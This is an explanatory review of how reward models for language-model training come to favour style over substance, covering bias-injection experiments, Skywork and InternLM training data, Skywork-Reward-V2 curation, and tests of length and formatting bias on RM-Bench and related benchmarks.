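Zhang and colleagues also tested causation, which counting alone cannot establish, by adding biased pairs to a cleaned dataset. From UltraFeedback, they kept the 71,600 pairs whose quality ratings differed by more than one point, then deleted every example that contained the pattern under study. They mixed in a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They then trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture for one pass through the data. The table shows how often the formatted version won on the test pairs.

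| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

About 100 examples, or 0.14 per cent of the 71,600 pairs, moved the preference for lists from neutral to 71.5 per cent, and about 500 moved the preference for bold to 88 per cent. When the researchers injected both patterns, with 0.70 per cent bold and 1.40 per cent lists, the bold versions won 83 per cent of the time and the list versions 80 per cent. They used more list pairs in that run because bold had tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. After they deleted every bold example, bold versions still won 57.5 per cent of the time, although with 200 test pairs that is only just outside what chance would produce.

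The injected pairs have such a large effect partly because the two answers in each pair differ only in the pattern. Putting weight on the pattern is therefore the natural way to lower the loss, and the base data contain no examples that push the other way. In the notation above, q is 1, so no finite β is best and the weight keeps growing throughout training. One per cent of ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways, would probably have a smaller effect. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the injected ones, and a win rate measures how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much.

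### What Skywork and InternLM trained on

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the data behind Skywork's first-generation models in *Skywork-Reward*. They began with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973, generally rounded to 80K.

| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
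| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM |

People labelled only 17 per cent of these pairs, while ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled 73 per cent. It scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Any style that ArmoRM favours could pass into the new models this way, and using only the highest and lowest of five answers makes that more likely. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM chose the bold version of an answer 98 per cent of the time, though it was neutral about lists. The Skywork team also noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama higher than those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so the team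 subtracted small amounts from the smaller model's scores before selecting pairs.

The collection only partly controls for length. OffsetBias, which makes up about a tenth of the pairs, is designed to counter biases such as the preference for longer answers. Its rejected answers look well formed but contain specific errors. The team selected Magpie pairs by source model, ArmoRM score and type of task, with no rule about length. It also kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which had outperformed the alternatives it tried but has no term that discounts length. OffsetBias does not reliably help with formatting either. In a version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned on debiased data of this kind, the preference for bold was 77.5 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent in the original, but the preference for lists was 84 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent.

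InternLM's reward models had far more data. According to the Skywork paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory trained them on 2.4 million preference samples, some annotated by people and some generated by AI, and used a customised loss function. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes putting a domain-specific system prompt before each answer to be scored. This lets one model apply different standards to, say, chat and mathematics, but it does not hold length constant within a domain. The prompts might have contributed to the 20-billion-parameter model's results on RM-Bench, where style swayed its scores strongly in chat but not in mathematics, though this is a guess.

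### Do Skywork's labels explain its models' preferences?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines Skywork's own 8- and 27-billion-parameter reward models and two smaller GRM models, all trained on a later version of the 80K collection. The five features it covers are length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). GPT-4o produced the counterfactual pairs using Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method, and three people judged each pair.

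On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. The models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. The disagreement rate exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but was only 12.6 per cent for structure, because people chose structured answers about as often as the models did.

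The human judgments used for comparison are unreliable for length. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six, roughly what random voting would produce. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and all three agreed on more than half.

To look for the source of these preferences, the researchers labelled 2,500 training pairs for each feature. When exactly one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. They also correlated the difference in each feature with people's and models' choices on the counterfactual pairs. Across the five features, the mean correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. People leaned slightly against these features while the models leaned towards them, which matters more than the paper's description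 of the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's.

This suggests that training turned small imbalances into larger preferences. Jargon fits that account well, but the other features complicate it. Structure had the larger of the two published imbalances, yet the models disagreed with people least about it, so a skew in the data need not produce a misaligned model. For length, the correlation in the training labels was close to the one for the human raters, who mostly preferred the shorter version, so the labels in this sample don't obviously explain the models' preference for longer responses. The paper also treats the training labels as human choices, although ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in the collection as Skywork described it. Some of the apparent gap between people and the models trained on their choices may be a gap between people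 and ArmoRM.

### Familiar writing

A reward model might also favour the manner of particular language models, whose answers fill its training data. Fein and colleagues tested for this with a measure of how typical an answer is of one model compared with others. For a language model m, they computed the log-probability of answer y to prompt x per byte of text, then subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other models:

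s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s over the other nine models

Subtracting the median corrects for ordinary, predictable text, which is likely under every model. If an answer has −0.50 per byte under one model and a median of −0.58 under the rest, its Δs is +0.08, and it is unusually typical of that model. The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers computed the rank correlation between Δs and reward over 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table below on 26 million curated pairs, a different collection from the one used for the first generation.

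| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | With Qwen2.5-7B | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.08 | 0.27 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

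A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks, and the strongest individual correlations, between 0.2 and 0.4, account for 4 to 16 per cent. The results held up when the researchers changed the correlation measure, the normalisation and the make-up of the panel.

The correlations do not establish Fein and colleagues' conclusion that model-specific style contaminates the rewards. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better than answers typical of Llama 2 or a model with half a billion parameters, and none of the reported checks controls for quality. The calculation also pools all prompts. If Qwen were relatively good at predicting code and reward models scored code answers highly, a correlation would appear without any preference for Qwen's style. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3 8B itself, so the pattern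 is not simply a preference for a reward model's own base.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give more direct evidence, in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, that reward models use the identity of the writer. They trained a small reward model, based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 25 times on overlapping parts of the same data, so that each pair of answers was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They then compared the probability of the correct label in the two cases to measure how much the model relied on having seen a pair to get it right. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which models had written the answers. The reward model favoured some writers over others, broadly in line with people's average ratings. When a person's preference went against that ranking, the reward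 model did somewhat worse on pairs from its training data and much worse on unseen pairs.

The reward model generalised well to unseen pairs when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but it often had to memorise pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. In some of the memorised pairs, the chosen answer was a single word.

These results are associations in small models, none of them from Skywork or InternLM, and Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained past the point of best validation accuracy. A partial rerun with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. If larger models behave similarly, accuracy on the training pairs will understate the bias, because a model can memorise the exceptions while still generally scoring longer answers higher. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers, which the memorised exceptions don't cover.

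## Skywork-Reward-V2: what better-curated data changed

If style preferences enter through the training pairs, better pairs should weaken them. Skywork tested this on a large scale in 2025 with Skywork-Reward-V2, keeping the plain Bradley–Terry loss and concentrating on improving the data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.5 per cent on RM-Bench Hard, where first-generation models had scored around 50 per cent or below.

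### From 40 million public pairs to 26 million

Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu et al.) describes SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and started from the 80K collection behind the first-generation models. Language models wrote a short description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that pair. Each round then had four steps.

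1. Human annotators judged a set of pairs with the help of these descriptions. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have code executed. They could consult language models, but the final decision was theirs. The results are the gold pairs.
2. The team trained a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair, the team retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label, then k = 8 when p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, when p > 0.5. A pair that the model got wrong brought in eight new ones, and a pair that it got right with p = 0.9 brought in one.
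4. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts. The team sampled each model repeatedly, put the two answers in random order and merged the verdicts. The newly labelled pairs joined the silver set for the next round.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The paper says people verified fewer than 500,000 of them. The real number may be much smaller, since a team labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months would finish about 100,000.

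The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage gave a pair's label a probability above 0.5, the pair was kept without further checks. Otherwise, language models judged it again, with gold pairs as examples. The team also trained a reward model on human-verified pairs alone. The team kept pairs whose labels agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 26 million pairs remained, and seven of the eight released models were trained on them. The eighth, an experimental version with "40M" in its name, was also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed.

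### Which steps could weaken style cues?

None of the data curation steps targets length or layout. Fact-checking is the most likely to reduce bias toward either, because it helps plain correct answers rank above polished wrong ones, so style predicts fewer of the preference labels.

Retrieval targets the reward model's errors, some of which style must have caused. But it probably reduces style bias less than this suggests, because it searches for similar prompts and task descriptions, not similar-looking answers. An error on a chemistry question brings in more chemistry questions, which need not include another long wrong answer. Merging the judgments of several language models cancels biases specific to any one of them, but not a bias toward long answers that they share.

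The second-stage filter could preserve a bias. If a public dataset wrongly labels a well-formatted answer as the better one, and the reward model also favors the formatting, its ranking will match the label and the pair will skip the language models' check.

To check whether the filter was reinforcing such errors, the team asked people to judge samples of its decisions. These judges agreed with 86 per cent of the labels it had kept and 92 per cent of those it had reversed. When the first-generation 8-billion-parameter model was the filter, they agreed with 69 and 57 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces spurious correlations. The result shows that the labels match human judgement better, but human judgement can also depend on style, and the test did not separate pairs by length or formatting.

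The paper's most direct remark about style is that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. This is plausible because contradictory labels cancel out on substance, leaving format as one of the few consistent signals. If so, removing contradictory pairs would weaken style cues even without targeting them. The team published no data on the experimental finding and calls it under-studied.

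Skywork-Reward-V2's formal ablations report averages over several benchmarks. By the eighth round, a reward model trained on the human-guided data averaged 79.0, compared with 74.2 for one trained on data filtered the same way but without human examples. Human labels improved overall accuracy, but it is unknown how much any single step contributed to Hard accuracy.

### The RM-Bench scores

The table gives the scores that Liu and colleagues report, with the estimates of discernment and style pull calculated as before.

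| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Gemma-2-27B (v0.2) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
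| V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

INF-ORM, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, is the paper's main example of style sensitivity. The text puts the model's gap between Normal and Hard at 36 points, but the table shows 26. The text also claims that the V2 models beat every earlier model in all three categories, but on Hard the three smallest do not beat InternLM2-20B, which scores 62.8 in the same table.

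The V2 scores seem to be pooled over all prompts. In the BIASREDUCER paper, Liu and colleagues got a pooled score of 60.0 for V2-Qwen3-1.7B, close to Skywork's 59.7, whereas weighting the domains equally would give 54.9. On pooled scores, the first-generation Llama 8B model has a discernment of about 0.70 and a style pull of about 0.61.

V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the same base model, but its discernment is more than 0.9 higher and its style pull is only about 0.2 lower. We can use the formula to estimate roughly how much each change contributed. Hard accuracy would have reached about 85 per cent if only discernment had improved and about 62 per cent if only style pull had fallen, so most of the gain came from better discernment.

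The smaller models support this reading. The three with fewer than 2 billion parameters have style pulls of 0.58 to 0.62, about the same as the first-generation 8B model, but they distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than it did. V2-Qwen3-1.7B's Hard scores in the BIASREDUCER tests fit the same pattern. It scored 49.0 in mathematics and 55.3 in code, compared with 28.4 and 30.7 for the first-generation 8B model. In chat it scored 31.5, slightly below the older model's 33.9, and in safety it scored about ten points lower.

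A better test of the data would hold the base model fixed and change only the training pairs. Results from two teams come close to that test. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Gemma 2 9B on the first-generation Skywork data and got an RM-Bench average of 66.9, with 42.4 on Hard. Skywork trained the same model on the V2 data and got an average of 86.1. The training settings differed, and pooling the prompts would raise the first average to about 69. The remaining gap of about 17 points is still far more than such details would normally explain.

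### Overlap with the benchmarks

RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from public test sets, so the Skywork team checked whether any were in the training data. The team removed every training example that shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. It then ran a stricter search for shared sequences of 5 to 13 across prompts and both answers, and used a large language model to separate true matches from common phrases. The model classified none of the newly flagged examples as real overlap. For the gold pairs, the team allowed no overlap. These searches detect shared wording, so they would miss a paraphrased question.

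### Two 8B models, one dataset

V2-Llama-3.1-8B and V2-Qwen3-8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their Hard scores are 16 points apart. Little of this gap comes from style, since their style pulls are similar (0.39 for Llama and 0.44 for Qwen). They differ more in discernment (1.64 for Llama and 1.07 for Qwen). The Llama model also leads on all six of the other benchmarks in the paper, including by 8 points on a test with verifiable answers, so the gap is not specific to RM-Bench.

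Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference between the Llama and Qwen models. V2-Llama-3.2-3B and V2-Qwen3-4B have almost identical scores, so Llama models are not simply better suited to the data. At the next size up, the RM-Bench average rises by nearly 12 points for Llama and by one point for Qwen. Gemma 2 9B scores 86.1, between the larger Llama and Qwen models.

The curation may have suited Llama 3.1 8B in particular. The team used that base model for its preliminary full training run. If the reward models that guided retrieval and filtering were also built on it, the procedure would have collected the pairs that this model needed to correct its own errors. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which was the same for every final run and may have suited some base models better than others. Both explanations are guesses, but the first could be tested by training a Qwen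 model on pairs that a Qwen reward model had helped to select.

### Small changes to prompts and answers

The two 8B models also differ in how they react to edits that should not matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typos, extra spaces around punctuation, or an irrelevant username or link. The other five change the answers by expanding them, reformatting them as structured Markdown, substituting synonyms, translating them, or both translating and expanding them.

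The audit measures confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer wins, before and after each edit. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To judge significance, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times and count how often the result is as large as the real one. The table shows some of their results for RM-Bench chat. A positive number means confidence fell.

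| Model | Significant losses, out of 10 | Expanded | Markdown | Synonyms | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 2 | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| First-generation Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| First-generation Gemma-2-27B | 0 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

By this count, the V2 model with the better RM-Bench score is the more fragile, and the first-generation Gemma model is the most robust of the four. But the audit measures whether a model's judgments are stable, not whether they are correct. Gemma's second release also had no significant losses, yet it scored 42.1 on Hard.

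The synonym and translation results also need careful interpretation. Replacing a key word can change an answer's meaning, as it did in the Schrödinger's cat example, and some loss of confidence would then be correct. The translation results may reflect poor handling of other languages, which is a real fault in a reward model but hardly a style bias.

V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in the right answer when the answers were longer or had more Markdown structure, and these are the two largest increases in the 26-model table. The audit does not flag them because it tests only for losses. The increases may be harmless, since a fuller answer gives the model more to judge, but V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best style scores of the four models and its confidence still changed the most with presentation.

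Zang and colleagues also checked whether their risk measure predicts training results. They used each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train one policy on clean data and one on perturbed data. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its perturbed-data policy did relative to its clean-data policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking models from the two extremes tends to inflate such a correlation.

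### Three tests of the same two models

The BIASREDUCER paper mainly presents a method for editing reward heads, but it also includes three style tests of V2-Qwen3-1.7B and InternLM2-7B as released.

| Test | V2-Qwen3-1.7B | InternLM2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 22.9 | 50.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 73.9 | 57.8 |

The models are nearly level on the first test, InternLM is far ahead on the second, and Skywork is far ahead on the third.

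The near tie on RM-Bench depends on how the domains are weighted. V2-Qwen3-1.7B leads in chat, safety and code, with a 30-point margin in code. InternLM2-7B leads by 18 points in mathematics, which supplies 40 per cent of the prompts. If the four domains were weighted equally, V2-Qwen3-1.7B would lead by eight points.

JudgeBiasBench is an existing benchmark of biases in models that judge text. The BIASREDUCER paper uses its seven subsets on superficial quality: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Each pair of answers includes a rewrite supplied by the benchmark. Only one subset tests length, so a model that handles long answers badly can still do well overall if it resists other influences, such as an assertive tone or an appeal to authority.

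The team itself built Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 human votes collected on Chatbot Arena. It kept English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter picked a clear winner. The longer answer had to be at least 1.3 times the length of the shorter one and contain at least as much Markdown. The team then sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter had preferred the shorter answer. It left the answers as written, so they are more natural than those in RM-Bench, but the two answers in a pair can differ in any respect, including accuracy.

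### Why a good predictor of votes can fail Arena-StyleConflict

Choosing the pairs by how the vote turned out makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 votes each compare a longer answer with a shorter one. The longer answer has a 70 per cent chance of winning in 800 of them, and the shorter answer has a 70 per cent chance in the other 200. The best possible forecaster picks the likelier winner each time and is right in about 70 per cent of votes.

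The shorter answer won 380 of the votes. The forecaster picked the shorter answer in 140 of these pairs and the longer one in 240, an accuracy of 37 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and always choosing the shorter answer would score 100.

V2-Qwen3-1.7B's 22.9 therefore does not prove that it favours longer answers more than voters do. It did much worse than InternLM2-7B on the conflict test, but the Skywork team found that it was better at predicting the winners of 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes not filtered in this way. It was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 for InternLM2-7B.

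A reward model that predicts human votes well doesn't necessarily judge correctness well, either. When the Skywork team trained reward models on one public dataset at a time, the model trained on 100,000 Arena votes predicted human votes most accurately, at 69.4 per cent. It averaged only 58.4 on RM-Bench, while a model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 70.2.

The two models can still be compared on Arena-StyleConflict because both scored the same 1,000 pairs. V2-Qwen3-1.7B chose the longer answer in 77 per cent of them and InternLM2-7B in 49 per cent, a difference much too large to be chance. The test cannot measure how much of the Skywork model's stronger preference for longer answers is excessive. InternLM2-7B is not indifferent to style despite its score near 50, since it lost about four in five comparisons on RM-Bench Hard chat, where the answers differ far more in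 length.

A balanced test would keep every clear vote between a longer and a shorter answer, whichever won, and report accuracy separately for the two outcomes. It would also compare the model's preference for longer answers with the voters'. Counting the model's choices would be misleading, because the ideal forecaster in the example picks the longer answer in 80 per cent of pairs, while voters do so in only 62 per cent. The forecaster's average predicted probability that the longer answer wins would be exactly 62 per cent. For a reward model, the equivalent figure is the average of σ(r(longer) − r(shorter)), provided its scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. This comparison would still use the voters' preferences as the standard, so finding out whether length had misled the voters too would require independent checks of which answers were correct.

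## Length: from rewarding long answers to penalising them

Older open reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Several newer ones, including models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, are worse at identifying a correct mathematics solution when it is padded. Yet across ordinary benchmark answers, the newer models' scores still rise with length. Both findings can be true because they use different measures of length preference.

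### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to test for length bias is to score answers to many different prompts and see whether the longer ones score higher. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted the lengths of 4,000 answers against their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons, and the scores rose strongly with length.

Pooling prompts in this way has a weakness that comes from the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss only ever compares answers to the same prompt, so adding three points to every answer to one prompt leaves it unchanged, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Training therefore does not fix how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. If a model happens to score higher on prompts that call for long answers, the pooled correlation can be positive even if the model dislikes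 padding. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Original answer | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Define a word | 50 words, score 1.0 | 100 words, score 0.5 |
| Compare two laws | 200 words, score 3.0 | 400 words, score 2.5 |
| Plan a long trip | 500 words, score 5.0 | 1,000 words, score 4.5 |

Padding costs half a point every time, but the rank correlation between length and score over all six answers is 0.83.

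A second method computes the correlation separately for each prompt and averages the results. In the example, it gives −1. This figure is more relevant to best-of-N, which chooses among answers to a single prompt. It can still mislead, because answers to the same prompt differ in more than length. If the shorter ones tend to skip a step, a reward model that scores complete answers higher will appear to reward length. The average can also be near zero even if the model scores long answers higher on some prompts and short ones higher on others.

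The third method uses counterfactual pairs that differ in length. It comes closest to isolating length, but the result depends on whether the rewriter adds repetition, explanation or new facts, and on what else it changes. Reber and colleagues print eight examples from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with ArmoRM's scores. One untidy answer about video games rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the rise came from tidier writing. The longer version scores higher in all eight examples when each original is compared with its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average, but in only five when the two rewrites are compared, by an average of 0.002.

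Eight examples are too few to estimate ArmoRM's preference, but the full results show the same pattern. The researchers tested ArmoRM, FsfairX and a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to reduce its biases, using film reviews as well as ELI5. Simply comparing long texts with short ones gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite did. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also checked their method on a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length. As they resampled the reviews to make positive ones longer, the simple estimate changed sharply while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

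### Padding correct mathematics solutions

Fein and colleagues tested whether padding a correct answer can make a reward model prefer a wrong one. They used questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, adding explanation and context but keeping the same final answer. The padded solutions averaged 477 words.

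Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the padded correct one. If length made no difference, a model's accuracy would be the same in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, padded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
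| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. Its score of 83.7 per cent therefore mostly measures how often it prefers the longer text. The four newer models all became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. V2-Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by enough to show that, on at least 14 in 100 questions, it ranked the concise correct solution above the wrong one but the padded correct solution below it. The Allen Institute's model did this on at least 25 in 100. These models fail even the weak requirement that presentation should not make a wrong answer rank above a correct one.

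The accuracies alone do not prove that the newer models penalise length. Padding might instead make their scores noisier, for example by making the calculation harder to pick out, which would pull accuracy towards 50 per cent without lowering the average score. All four models stayed above 50 per cent, which is consistent with noise. The experiment did not include a padded version of the wrong solution, which would help separate the two explanations. A model that penalises length should reject that version more often than the unpadded one, while a model whose scores become noisier with long text should reject it less often.

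There is indirect evidence that three of the four models penalise length. Removing the direction in each model's internal representation that separates long solutions from short ones raised accuracy on padded solutions by 8 points for V2-Qwen3-0.6B, 10 for V2-Qwen3-8B and 19 for the Allen Institute's model. Removing this direction should not reduce noise unrelated to length. V2-Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, so its smaller drop in accuracy may have another cause.

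The padding could also contain mistakes, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote it and the paper describes checking the original solutions but not the rewrites. A lower score for a muddled explanation would be fair. But mistakes probably aren't the only reason for the lower scores, because all the reward models scored the same rewrites and the one with the largest drop was not the best at spotting wrong answers in the concise comparison.

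Fein and colleagues call the newer models' behaviour overcorrection and attribute it to training data curated to remove a preference for verbosity. That explanation is doubtful for Skywork-Reward-V2, because none of the curation steps Skywork describes targets length. An untested explanation is that the people and language models that judged the pairs may have marked down repetitive answers, and the reward models learned to do the same.

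### Why the correlations are still positive

The same paper reports correlations between length and reward for all five models. The first column below gives the correlation across all RewardBench 2 answers pooled together. The other two average the correlations within each prompt, using 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
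|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The paper reports a mean absolute correlation of 0.10 for the AlpacaEval column. Because the mean is taken over absolute values, the Allen Institute model's slight preference for shorter answers counts towards it in the same way as the other models' preference for longer ones.

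Most of the gap between the first two columns probably comes from pooling answers across prompts. RewardBench 2 and AlpacaEval contain different answers, but pooling the same AlpacaEval answers and scores raised the mean absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.316. Roughly two thirds of the pooled figure therefore disappears when each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt.

A correction can therefore appear to work on pooled data but fail to remove length bias among answers to the same prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a way to adjust scores for length after training. When Fein and colleagues applied it to the AlpacaEval answers, the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.088 to −0.228, so the calibrated scores favoured shorter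 answers more strongly than the original scores had favoured longer ones.

V2-Llama-3.1-8B's remaining correlation of 0.134 on AlpacaEval is compatible with its lower accuracy on padded solutions. Longer answers in the AlpacaEval sample may also be more complete, whereas the rewriter in the padding test made already complete solutions nearly three times as long. This difference also helps explain why the V2 models favour RM-Bench's longer versions, which contain more information.

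The relationship between length and score may not be linear. Scores could rise with length over the usual range and fall beyond it, which a single correlation would not show. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore uses a small model to fit the shape of the relationship.

If length and score followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.134, best-of-64 selection would pick answers about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. That shift is modest, and some of it would reflect better content.

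### Do longer answers deserve higher scores?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to what the extra words contain. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy.

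In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, while concise answers usually lost. A panel of 25 people from the technology industry also preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 61.6 per cent of the time, but the concise answer only 10.8 per cent.

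The benefit of length had a limit. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers in different length bands, its win rate against ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, rose and then fell:

| Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten older reward models, including two DeBERTa models and a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model. All ten ranked detailed answers first and concise ones last. Human raters produced the same order, although the paper presents the models' ranking as length bias. The InternLM2 model's average scores were 0.43 for concise answers, 1.56 for ordinary ones and 2.42 for detailed ones. If these scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the gaps correspond to a preference of roughly 76 per cent for ordinary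 over concise answers and 70 per cent for detailed over ordinary. The human figures were 89 and 62 per cent, so on this rough comparison the model undervalued the first increase in detail and overvalued the second.

The experiment does not fully separate information from length. Asking for a detailed answer changes both, and the entropy estimate rises with word count. The pasted answers are the clearest evidence that length alone does not improve a rating, but GPT-4 judged them, and a reward model might behave differently.

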